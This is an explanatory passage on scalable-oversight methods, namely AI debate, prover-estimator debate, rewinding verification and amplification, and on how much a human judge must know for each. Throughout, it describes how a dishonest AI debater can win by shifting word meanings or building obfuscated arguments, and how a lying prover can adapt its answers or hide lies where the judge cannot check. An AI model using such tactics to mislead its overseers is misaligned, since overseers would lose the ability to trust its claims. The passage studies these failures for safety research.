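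This exclusion could be a serious limitation for more capable systems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system trained through debate is safe enough to do research inside an AI company. It lists as a weak point that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. Research taste is a likely case. An experienced researcher may see that a project will fail without being able to derive this from anything a judge would accept. Even if such knowledge can in principle be turned into a step-by-step argument, Buhl and colleagues think the argument might have to be very large.

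The prime-counting method sometimes avoids this problem. Suppose Alice says that a rule of thumb predicted correctly in 900,000 out of a million past cases. She can state the number of successes in each half of the records, and Bob can contest one half. If they keep splitting the contested part this way, after about 20 splits the judge has to look up only one case. Irving and colleagues describe a debate of this kind about the average of a large data set, and say that the debaters must be able to calculate the figure for every disputed subset and the judge must understand which cases each subset contains. A model that picked up its rule during training generally can't list the examples it learned from, so it can't count the successes in each half. Somebody must also have kept genuine records, and the judge must be able to recognise a successful prediction.

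The judge may also have difficulty combining evidence. If Alice has ten weak reasons to think a project will fail, the judge needs a way to decide how strong they are together. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but are unsure about other cases. A judge who doesn't understand probability would first have to be convinced that its rules are sound. More advanced debaters might need methods of reasoning that no human yet understands, and it could be impossible to convince anyone that those methods are sound.

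In the examples above, the main loss is that debate can settle fewer claims, because the honest debater knows something but can't prove it to this judge. If the judge then declines to reach a verdict, little harm is done. Irving and colleagues would tell judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, if the debater can also show that the ignorance is justified. Buhl and colleagues are more worried about false claims that a debater can defend successfully.

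### Words that change meaning on the way down

Narrowing a debate to one leaf removes the leaf from its context, which a dishonest debater can exploit. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four. She can support this by saying there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob contests the second statement, Alice says that "between" includes both ends, so the two primes are 5 and 7. Each of her statements is now true on its own, but she has counted 5 twice.

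The judge here may know everything about prime numbers that the dispute requires, but lacks a fact about the debate itself, namely how Alice needed to use the word "between" in the part of her argument that nobody is now examining. Buhl and colleagues point out that more judging doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Even if humans examined every leaf in the tree, each could look correct under its own reading of a term while the argument as a whole was invalid.

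In their debates about physics, Barnes and colleagues found that a dishonest debater could exploit ambiguity even in ordinary terms. One debate was about an iceberg that floats in a tub of water and contains a large air bubble, which then escapes. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the honest debater attacked. The honest debater had at most 250 characters to explain the switch, and in practice this didn't work reliably.

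One remedy is to show the judge more of the debate. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, the judge decides who won the last round but can read earlier rounds to find out what its terms mean. This takes time, and a long debate may be more than a person can follow. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the human can understand only three consecutive statements at once. In theory, a judge with such a narrow window can still decide any problem in PSPACE, just as an amateur can check a game of Go by confirming that each move is legal and then looking at the final score. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' results also show that reading very little can be enough. But unlike a Go position, which shows everything that matters about the moves before it, a sentence about "the iceberg" doesn't show which meaning the speaker relied on forty statements earlier. Irving and colleagues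 suspect that people restricted to a window would make more mistakes.

Cross-examination deals with the problem more directly by letting Bob question a copy of Alice taken at the moment she made her original claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob will later attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. Bob asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it covers only the ice, Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling water. If it says the air is included, he attacks the claim that the whole thing sinks lower, since the air has escaped. He can ask about ten times, quote whichever answer he likes, and show the judge any contradiction between the copies' answers. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what Bob quotes.

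Cross-examination extends the problems debate can theoretically solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Those solutions can be far too long for the judge to read. Bob can ask a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate about any single symbol, so her answers work like a complete written solution that she can't change. He looks for an error in it, and the judge reads only the few symbols involved.

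Barnes and colleagues thought that a sufficiently evasive debater might still find a way around cross-examination. Buhl and colleagues say that prover-estimator debate, the later protocol they use as an example, doesn't catch shifts in meaning between subclaims, and they hope someone will combine the two methods. Cross-examination also can't supply a fact about the world, because every copy of a debater who is lying about an unseen coin can consistently say "tails".

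### The ten medicines in front of a judge

In the case of the ten medicines, one debater, the accuser, says that the patient's list contains a dangerous pair. The other, the defender, says that the list is safe. The accuser names one of the 45 pairs, and the defender disputes one of the three facts that would make it dangerous. The judge then decides whether that fact is true. The list is dangerous exactly when

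∃ pair ∀ fact: the fact is true of that pair,

so one statement from each debater is enough.

Suppose the accuser names clarithromycin, an antibiotic, and colchicine, a gout medicine. If the pair is dangerous for this patient, three claims are true: clarithromycin slows the breakdown of colchicine, colchicine is toxic at the level it reaches, and the patient's kidneys can't clear the excess. The defender has to dispute one of these claims, and whichever it is, the hurried pharmacist finds it true, so the accuser wins. If the list is safe, at least one such claim is false for every pair the accuser could name. For this pair it might be the third, because the patient's kidneys work well. The defender disputes that claim, the pharmacist looks at the kidney results, and the defender wins.

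The pharmacist had time for three checks but needed only one, because the debaters narrowed the dispute to a single fact. Checking the whole list directly could have taken 135 checks. To win, the accuser of a dangerous list must know which pair to name, and the defender of a safe list must know which fact fails, since a guess would be right only a third of the time. The pharmacist must still be able to check every one of the 135 facts, because the debate could have ended at any of them.

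The logician can follow the debate perfectly. Once the defender disputes the third fact, the logician knows that the whole case depends on the patient's kidneys. The accuser says that they can't clear the excess, and the defender says that they can. The accuser might produce the genuine laboratory report, which shows a creatinine level of 300. The defender replies that 300 is normal, and the accuser says that a healthy level is usually below about 110. The logician can't tell which of them is right, so the defender has no reason to give up the lie. Cross-examination won't help if each debater's copies keep to the same story. The debate has reduced 135 unknown facts to one, but that one is no easier to settle.

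## Do protocols that need fewer human judgments also need less knowledge?

A judge has to make some number of judgments in each run of a protocol, and has to be able to answer any question that might come up. In the ten medicines example, debate cut the number of judgments from as many as 135 to one, but the judge still had to be able to answer any of the 135 questions.

Theorists have worked mainly on reducing the number of human judgments, because human time is expensive. Needing fewer judgments can also indirectly help a human who lacks knowledge. A hospital that couldn't pay a specialist to answer 135 questions might pay for one answer, so the logician could send the specialist the disputed question about the kidneys and use the reply. This works only if somebody can find out the answer.

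### A written-out transcript and one challenge

In the original debate game, an honest debater may need an exponential number of steps to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is called doubly efficient because the judge also has much less work to do than the honest debater.

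They describe a task as a set of instructions, M, which can be in ordinary language and can call an oracle, O. The oracle again covers human judgment and outside sources such as web searches and sensors. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse the rest statistically. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires a call to the oracle.

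The simplest version of the debate has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including her prediction of each answer the oracle would give.
2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and whatever earlier steps it depends on, and checks it with at most one call to the oracle.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, her transcript contains at least one wrong step, and Bob can find it by carrying out the instructions himself. If every step is right, he has no error to show the judge. The judge calls the oracle at most once, however long the transcript is. The debaters' predictions don't count as human judgments, since they draw on what the models have already learned about how people answer.

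Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that the debaters be able to write out their reasoning so that careful human analysis, however extensive, could judge whether it was correct. The theorem then guarantees only that one check gives the same result as checking everything, so a judge who would get stuck on a step during a full review will also get stuck when Bob points to it. The protocol needs only one human judgment, but that judgment could be on any question that the instructions could put to the oracle.

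Suppose Alice drops a study because of how it assigned students to groups, Bob objects, and the judge doesn't know whether the method was sound. This can't happen in the basic model, because the oracle always answers yes or no. The essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* extends the model by adding "I don't know" as a third answer. The instructions must cover that case. If they tell the judge to keep every study the judge can't assess, flawed studies stay in the analysis. If they tell the judge to drop every such study, the conclusion rests only on the research this judge happens to understand. They could also have the judge send the question to a statistician, who would supply the missing knowledge from outside.

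People also disagree with each other, so the 2023 paper includes a version in which the oracle's answers are partly random. Alice might state a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in the study. If Bob objects, human raters answer the question, and Alice wins if the fraction who agree is close enough to 3/4. The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the transcript, but it can be enormous. It depends on K, a limit on how far errors in the oracle's probabilities can shift the probability of the final answer. With K = 1, the protocol as written compares Alice's figure with the raters' to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million ratings by the paper's formula. A practical version would have to use a much coarser comparison.

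In this version, if the raters don't understand the question and guess, they will split evenly, and Alice can correctly predict a probability of 1/2. Bob then has no error to point to, although nobody has found out whether the study is flawed. The theorem requires the whole procedure to give the right answer with a probability of more than 2/3, which it won't do if too many steps are guesses.

### How few bits the judge has to read

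In the circuit protocol from the previous section, Alice writes out the output of every gate and Bob points to a wrong one. The judge has to read about log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) extends this to everything that debate can decide by applying the same protocol to the judge's own work. In an ordinary debate, the judge reads the transcript and runs a checking procedure on it. Alice can instead run that procedure as a circuit that computes the verdict, and the judge checks only the gate that Bob contests.

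Suppose the question is 1,000 bits long and the checking circuit has 1,000³ gates, or a billion. The judge then reads about 33 bits. In general, for a circuit with nᶜ gates, the judge reads about c log₂ n + 3 bits, which is O(log n), or growth no faster than a fixed multiple of log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, so the problems that a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the solver an "advice" string of polynomial length for each input length, shared by all inputs of that length.

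The advice is a kind of background knowledge, and the proof of the converse shows how much of it a judge might need. A judge who reads 33 bits, using each one to decide where to look next, follows one path through a set of instructions with up to 2³³ − 1 branching points, or about 8.6 billion. In the proof, the judge receives these instructions as advice, written out as a table. With a regular circuit, the judge doesn't need such a large table, because they can go straight to the gate Bob names.

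If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, in the worst case. When the dispute ends on an input bit that the judge can't read, Alice can write either value and make every later gate consistent with it. The theorem involves no human judgment in the usual sense, because the judge only compares bits with a rule for AND or OR. It is still an open problem how questions about human values would change the count.

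### When neither debater can find the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the full argument, which may be far too long. Suppose an AI system can answer a question in 1,000 steps, but justifying each step to a person takes another 1,000, so the complete human-checkable transcript has a million steps. An obvious way to shorten it is for Alice to write the 1,000-step version, let Bob choose one step, and expand only that step, for a total of 2,000 steps.

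*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* analyses this shortcut assuming that anything the debaters know can be broken down into steps a person can judge. This is reasonable when the judge's reasoning is limited, but it fails when the judge is missing a contingent fact, because no series of questions to people who didn't see the coin will reveal how it landed.

Even when the assumption holds, Bob may not know which step to choose. In the earlier example, dividing 2¹⁵⁹⁰ by 1591 leaves a remainder of 471. If 1591 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 1591 must have smaller factors, although this calculation doesn't reveal them. Computers can quickly run similar tests on numbers with hundreds of digits, but factoring such numbers can be so hard that common forms of encryption rely on the difficulty.

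Barnes and Christiano use this gap in *Debate update* to explain obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, has no prime factors except itself. She picks some number X and supports her claim by saying that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob has run the test and knows that at least one of these statements is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which. If he knew, he could keep narrowing the interval until he found a factor. Instead he can only guess, and the debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor. The judge, who has all the knowledge this leaf requires, does the division, correctly finds Alice's last statement true, and declares her the winner.

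Bob could insist that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, sound proof. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would cause trouble, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than testing. They were more worried about their debates between people on physics questions. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way.

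Their honest arguments were long too. Two of the trees had around 30 nodes with less than half of each tree written out, and the largest disagreement at a leaf was between probabilities of about 100 and 96 per cent. This makes the judge's task much harder than deciding whether a claim is probably true. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each has a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.96³⁰, or about 29 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, it is 74 per cent. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99 per cent confident at a leaf to favour the honest side, and thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

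A knowledgeable judge also shortens the argument. Experts use concepts that compress a lot of reasoning, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. Barnes and Christiano observe that an expert can often be justifiably 90 per cent confident in an answer without being able, in a reasonable time, to justify it through steps a layperson could check. If a colleague who shares the expert's concepts can accept in one step what a layperson needs fifty steps to check, a dishonest debater has fewer steps in which to hide a flaw. In this respect, a judge's lack of knowledge at the leaves makes the reasoning problem worse.

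### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate as the standard. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and she loses the same amount if she got it backwards.

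Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true. He can also state that they are never all true, so he still rejects Alice's conclusion. If Alice picks a subclaim at random, she will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way one level down, his error shrinks to about one point, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

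Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't reliably improve on. The bound on how much more computation he needs than Alice includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the guarantee is practical only when each claim is split into a few subclaims.

An honest Alice can win only if her argument isn't too sensitive to errors in its subclaims. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim taken alone has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. In an example adapted from the paper, 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Overturning 10 of the 40 at random always removes the majority, although each had only a 1/4 chance of being overturned. With ε = 1/4, the conclusion changes with probability 1, so ρ is 4. The claim that none of the 45 pairs of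 medicines is dangerous is much less stable. If one pair chosen at random is dangerous, the claim is certainly false, although each pair had only a 1/45 chance of being the dangerous one, so ρ is 45.

Stability determines how much training the method needs. If Bob picked one of ten subclaims at random at each of five levels, he would find a single hidden flaw about once in 10⁵ (100,000) debates. With ρ = 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4⁵ (about 1,000) debates to get a useful training signal. But if every subclaim must be true for the conclusion to hold, ρ equals the number of subclaims and the advantage disappears. A true claim that Alice can support only through unstable splits will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated false one.

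Their July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability. An earlier preprint limited the errors in *conditional* probabilities, the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others, and its main theorem contained a mistake. The corrected definition limits the errors in *marginal* probabilities, the probability of each subclaim taken alone. This allows more patterns of error, and a stable argument has to withstand all of them. For example, ten subclaims that are each 90 per cent likely could all be true together 90 per cent of the time, or never, as in the example of the single hidden flaw.

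In the paper's example of how recursive debate could reach an easy leaf, an AI has written a large pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program). A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to a single call to a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can settle this by looking up which version is installed.

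The judge doesn't have to understand the pull request, but must know where to find the version number and have permission to look at it. An outside contractor with no access to the production system would be in the same position as the judge of the unseen coin.

A judge who can't answer is a particular problem in prover-estimator debate. For an honest Alice to win, the rewards must grow from round to round, so that her gain when Bob is caught exceeds her earlier losses. The last and largest reward depends on the human's answer. Without that answer, Bob could reject a true claim, give consistently low probabilities through to the last round, and never be penalized. The theorem assumes an oracle that always answers. Developers might at least notice the problem, because Alice's average reward would fall below the level the theory predicts for successful training.

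### Checking without an honest opponent

All of these protocols need an opponent able and willing to argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask what a judge can do with only one AI system, which may be lying. Complexity theorists have long known that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But the verifier catches lies using the mathematical structure of the computation, and an oracle has no visible structure.

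Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method can work efficiently for every computation with an oracle. To see why, suppose the final answer is whether an odd number of a million human judgments were "yes". Changing one judgment reverses the answer, and nothing in the other 999,999 reveals the change. In a debate, the opponent would point to the false judgment, but with one prover, the judge would have to check nearly all of them.

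The problem becomes manageable if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same even when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A prover must then falsify more than that fraction to support a false conclusion, so enough random checks will probably find a false answer. If ε is 0.1, each check misses with a probability below 0.9, and the probability that 44 checks all miss is below 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1 per cent. The number of checks needed depends on ε and hardly at all on the number of answers. Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgment more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority view of several people. These methods help with occasional mistakes, but not when the answer depends on a fact that none of the people know.

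Their other solution needs only one query and applies when the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Any database can take this form. For a database with two entries, a and b, at positions 0 and 1, the straight line a + t(b − a) also gives a value at every other position, such as 3b − 2a at t = 3. (The actual protocol does this arithmetic in a finite number system.) Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a lie is likely to show up at a random point. However, the value at a typical point depends on every entry, so whoever supplies the one number the judge asks for needs the whole database. If no trustworthy source can supply it, the judge has no other check. Human judgment also doesn't obviously extend in this way. If positions 0 and 1 stood for the questions "Is this study flawed?" and "Is that one?", position 3 would not correspond to any question a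 person could answer.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for robust computations that requires fewer queries to the oracle. The judge needs about 1/ε queries, times a factor that depends on the acceptable risk of error. A lying prover can try to adapt each answer to the questions it has already received. But a judge who controls the computer running an AI system can save the system's state, ask one question, restore the saved state, and ask another. The restored system has no memory of the first question, so it can't adapt its answer unless it was able to save information in storage that the judge doesn't restore.

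Unlike some of the protocols of Chen and colleagues, rewinding doesn't rely on the assumption that certain computational problems are hard. Guan and colleagues question whether it is prudent to rest oversight on such assumptions while AI brings them under increasing scrutiny.

They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that saw six nonzero pixels of an image and voted on whether they came from a given digit. The computation took a majority vote over between 256 and about 67 million views. At every size, the verifier checked a median of between 74 and 80 votes. The classifier was right on only 59.4 per cent of random views, and the verifier confirmed only that most of the classifier's votes favoured a certain digit. The researchers had selected images for which the majority was correct, so the experiment measured how many judgments the verifier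 needed but did not measure how much the judge had to know.

Robustness gives a judge some protection against missing facts. Suppose ε is 0.1, so a false conclusion requires more than 10 per cent of the answers to be wrong. If the judge can't answer 3 per cent of the questions and skips them, more than 7 per cent of the answers must still be wrong and open to checking. The judge then needs 64 random picks instead of 44 to reduce the risk of missing every lie to 1 per cent. If more than 10 per cent of the questions are ones the judge can't answer, the prover can put all its lies there, and no number of spot checks will find them.

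Even this much ignorance is too much in the example of the ten medicines. If exactly one pair is dangerous, a prover can make the whole list look safe by changing one of the 135 answers, and the lie will succeed if the judge can't check that answer.

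## What must the human know in amplification?

In debate, a capable opponent chooses the claim the judge has to settle. Amplification has no opponent, so the human decides what to ask, combines the replies, and answers the smallest questions alone. Someone who can do one of these tasks may be unable to do another.

### How the model learns from the human

Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for a human expert, H, who answers a question by putting subquestions to several copies of a model, X. Four processes run side by side:

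1. H and the copies of X answer a sample of questions, and the developers record the sessions.
2. Another model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would ask and how H would answer.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, with the help of X, answers a much larger number of questions.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without any subquestions.

H′ needs comparatively few examples, because it only has to imitate how H splits questions and combines replies. X doesn't have to reproduce H's breakdown and may learn a quicker method. The breakdown can even be clumsy, because if ten copies working together do 10 per cent better than one copy, X can still learn from their answers.

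If X came to match the combined system perfectly, then X = Amplifyᴴ(X). HCH is the ideal system for which this holds. One way to build it up is to let HCH₀ be the human working alone and to define

HCHₙ₊₁ = Amplifyᴴ(HCHₙ).

In HCH₁ the human consults people who work alone, and in HCH₂ the human consults people who can each consult others who work alone. HCH is the limit of HCHₙ as n grows.

Adding levels to the tree doesn't help when nobody in it knows or can find out a fact the answer depends on. Suppose nobody knows how a coin landed and nobody can look. The people at the bottom will give the same answers whether it shows heads or tails. The people above them learn about the coin only from those answers, so their answers will also be the same either way, and so on to the top. This differs from the debate about the unseen coin, where the debaters knew the result but couldn't prove it.

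Limited reasoning is different, because each person in the tree only has to do a little reasoning. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, coined the term *factored cognition* for breaking up difficult thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question such as "What does a field theory look like in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken?" Most people couldn't learn enough physics in that time. If they could delegate tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes and another 100 copies to call on, 10,101 people would do about 2,500 hours of work, more than a working year. But nobody in the tree could spend more than 15 minutes learning physics, and whatever one copy came to understand would have to reach the others in a reply they could absorb within their own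 15 minutes. Ought left open which tasks couldn't be done this way.

### Asking, combining and answering

Thirty-one dominoes can't cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. Each domino covers two neighbouring squares, one of each colour, but the removed corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. A child could answer the subquestions "How many black squares are left?" and "How many black squares does a domino cover?", and combining the answers is simple. The hard part is thinking to ask about colour. A person who doesn't think of it could still split the problem by where the first domino goes, then the next, and a large enough tree of subquestions would eventually rule out every arrangement.

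Sometimes a person can work out which subquestions matter by reasoning alone, and then a bigger tree may make up for a lack of insight. Often it takes knowledge of the domain. When Christiano and colleagues break down the choice between two transit systems, their list includes the interest rate on the city's debt and the cost of getting passengers from the station to their destination. Someone who doesn't know that cities borrow money to build railways won't ask about interest rates. The final answer will look complete anyway, with nothing to show that a question is missing, whereas a false reply may strike somebody as odd.

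The human can also ask the copies for help with this, such as by first asking "What should I find out before comparing two transit systems?" A copy with 15 minutes to spend on that question alone may think of something the human missed. But it won't think of municipal debt if the human it imitates has never heard of it.

*Knowing how the answers combine* is a separate requirement. Suppose a patient tests positive for a disease that affects 1 person in 100. The test detects 90 per cent of cases, and 9 per cent of healthy people also test positive. Among 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill will test positive, and so will about 89 of the 990 who are healthy, so the patient's chance of being ill is 9 in 98, or about 9 per cent. Many people who know all three figures would still say that the patient is probably ill. The correct rule for combining these figures is derivable, so a copy with enough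 time could work it out. Other rules are contingent. For example, people learn from pharmacology that two medicines are dangerous together only if three particular conditions hold.

Finally, somebody has to *answer the smallest questions unaided*. Splitting a question further helps only while the parts are easier than the whole, and a question like "How did the coin land?" has no easier parts.

### Looking a fact up

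Many questions come with more material than one person could take in, such as a hundred-page design document. Christiano and colleagues call this material the context. H can look at small parts of it when needed, and they hope that H can divide a question about the whole document into questions about smaller and smaller parts, until each depends on one isolated fact. H can often do this without having read the document. For example, to find the largest risks in a design, H can ask for the risks in each chapter and then compare them.

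Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five tasks, increasing the size of each from 8 to 64 during training. A short hand-written algorithm played the part of the human, H. H gets facts from the context by asking *primitive questions*, which immediately return the correct answer without going through X.

| Task | Context at full size | What H can look up | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
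| Apply a reordering of items up to 63 times | A reordering of 64 items | Where one application sends an item | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable | 64 definitions that refer to one another, and an 8 × 8 table | One definition or one table entry | 6,000 |
| Find the label of the group a point belongs to | 64 points in 8 connected groups, one labelled point in each | A random neighbour of a point, or a point's label | 20,000 |
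| Find the shortest route between two points | 64 points and 128 one-way links | A random neighbour, or whether a link exists | 24,000 |
| Add up the values that match a pattern | A function on strings of six bits | The value for one string | 10,000 |

To find where item x ends up after 13 applications of a reordering, H asks X where x goes after six applications, asks where the resulting item goes after six more, and looks up one more step. H has to know that 13 = 6 + 6 + 1 and that applications can be chained. H doesn't need to know the particular reordering, which is different each time.

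The shortest-route task shows that H doesn't always need to know the best subquestion. To find the first step of a route, H asks X for a suggestion, then gets an alternative by asking X again or picking a random neighbour of the starting point. H checks that both are neighbours, asks X how far each is from the destination, and keeps the closer one. This can improve even a poor first suggestion, as long as H can tell which of two suggestions is better.

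X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification called on H between 6,000 and 24,000 times. At least for these tasks, then, training required far fewer examples of how to break a problem down than it did solutions.

The results date from 2018 and concern small puzzles whose breakdowns a programmer can write out in a few lines. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can break down interesting real questions. The puzzles also avoid the problem of missing facts, because every relevant fact is in the context and every lookup is correct. A real design document may leave out a crucial fact. If nobody has tested the soil under a proposed bridge, a tree of readers can establish that none of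 the document's hundred pages mentions the soil, provided somebody thinks to ask, but it can't find out whether the ground will hold.

When H got inconsistent or inconclusive replies, the algorithm returned a question mark instead of an answer. People in the tree would need a similar way to report that a fact is missing, so that those above them don't mistake a guess for knowledge.

### Facts the model already knows

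In the 2018 design, X begins by answering at random, so everything it learns must come from H or from lookups. Developers today would more likely start with a pretrained language model, which has already learned a huge number of facts from text, including some that H doesn't know.

If H relays a fact from X without knowing whether it is true, the fact enters the system unchecked. Suppose H asks X how long expedited passport service takes. X says two weeks, and H, who doesn't know, passes this on. The training target is then "two weeks", which X would have said anyway, so training doesn't change X's answer. If X had said six weeks, the target would have been "six weeks". The condition X = Amplifyᴴ(X) holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Circular reasoning within HCH can similarly leave an answer supported only by itself.

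H could refuse to relay anything H doesn't know and can't look up. H would then answer "I don't know", and X would learn to give the same answer, even if it could have given the right one. Developers would lose much of what makes a pretrained model useful.

Between these extremes, H can check some of what X says. X may be able to name an official web page that H can open, or supply a witness, such as the factors of a large number. H can also ask about observable consequences. Asking more copies of X is a weak check, because they may all make the same mistake. H could also inspect X's knowledge written out as instructions, as Barnes proposed for recognising huskies.

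### What people did with fragments

Ought and others have tested parts of this process with people. *Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment from late 2018 in which each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then handed over the notes and code to somebody new. The groups solved some problems but were less efficient than one person working alone. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a next step that didn't require understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. An organiser couldn't tell whether the groups struggled because of the problems, the teams or the software. The players lacked time and an overview of the problem more than facts, so the experiment provides little evidence about missing knowledge.

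A later experiment by Ought (2020) separated people more strictly. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Participants who hadn't read the review then each judged one step, such as whether some quotations supported a subclaim, without seeing the other steps. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed.

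Without any evidence, participants guessed correctly on 20 of 51 claims, so they had no useful background knowledge of the answers. With subclaims and quotations, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69 per cent. After seeing the data, the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave this result, and two other settings they reported gave 59 and 55 per cent. Participants also varied widely in how they judged the same step.

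Under one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics were the reason for the excitement. In fact, the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation in the review showed what was missing.

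Working in fragments also hid facts from the judges. In another review, the words "kids" and "brats" seemed to show that a group of activists were in high school, but elsewhere the review mentioned that one of them was a college graduate, so anybody who had read the whole page could have spotted the mistake.

The experts had already chosen the subclaims, so this experiment tested whether people could judge and combine evidence, but not whether they could ask the right questions. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025) tested these abilities separately in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*. They gave 40 online workers questions that required several facts, such as where the 40th president of the United States was born. When the workers had the subquestions and their answers, they combined them correctly 97.3 per cent of the time. They split questions correctly 78.2 per cent of the time, and their most common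 mistake was to leave out the step that combined the parts. They correctly identified whether a question needed one fact or several only 67.9 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and they had just worked through many examples of both kinds.

In amplification, a person who doesn't see that a question has several steps will probably answer it directly and never use the copies that could have helped. This happened even with everyday questions, where people know what a president is and that presidents are born somewhere, and it may well be more common in an unfamiliar field. The workers also received the relevant facts whenever they had to find an answer, so the 97.3 per cent applies to people combining correct replies on subjects they understood.

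### Ramanujan's continued fraction

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan could hear a hard problem and give the answer at once. By one account, he saw that the answer should be a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains a further fraction, and so on), asked himself which one, and had it. Rohin Shah, quoted in the essay *Intuition*, offered this as a reason to doubt factored cognition, because it "does not sound very decomposable". If experts get their best results through flashes of insight that they can't explain, people with 15 minutes each may have no way to reproduce those results.

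*Intuition* argues that such flashes are not special. Nobody can observe how their own brain works out where a ball will land, or how it comes up with 40 on seeing 8 × 5. People call a result intuitive when they can't justify it afterwards. On this view, all thinking consists of steps whose inner workings are hidden, which the essay calls *cognitive primitives*, and Ramanujan had much more powerful ones than most people. Factored cognition requires only that the people in the tree have the primitives the task calls for, not that anyone can break those primitives up.

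This reply makes the objection less mysterious but leaves much of its force, as the essay goes on to argue. People acquire such primitives through talent and long experience with many problems, perhaps thousands of hours, and nobody in the tree has that long. Using an expert as the human gives the tree a good initial set of primitives, but that set can't grow much.

For Hubinger, it also matters which people are chosen. Amplification requires that people can break hard tasks into easier ones, but only the people whose work the developers collect need to be able to do this, and they may have had extensive training. For the objection to succeed, the tasks must also be impossible without flashes of insight. As with the dominoes, a tree might take a long and tedious route to something Ramanujan saw at once.

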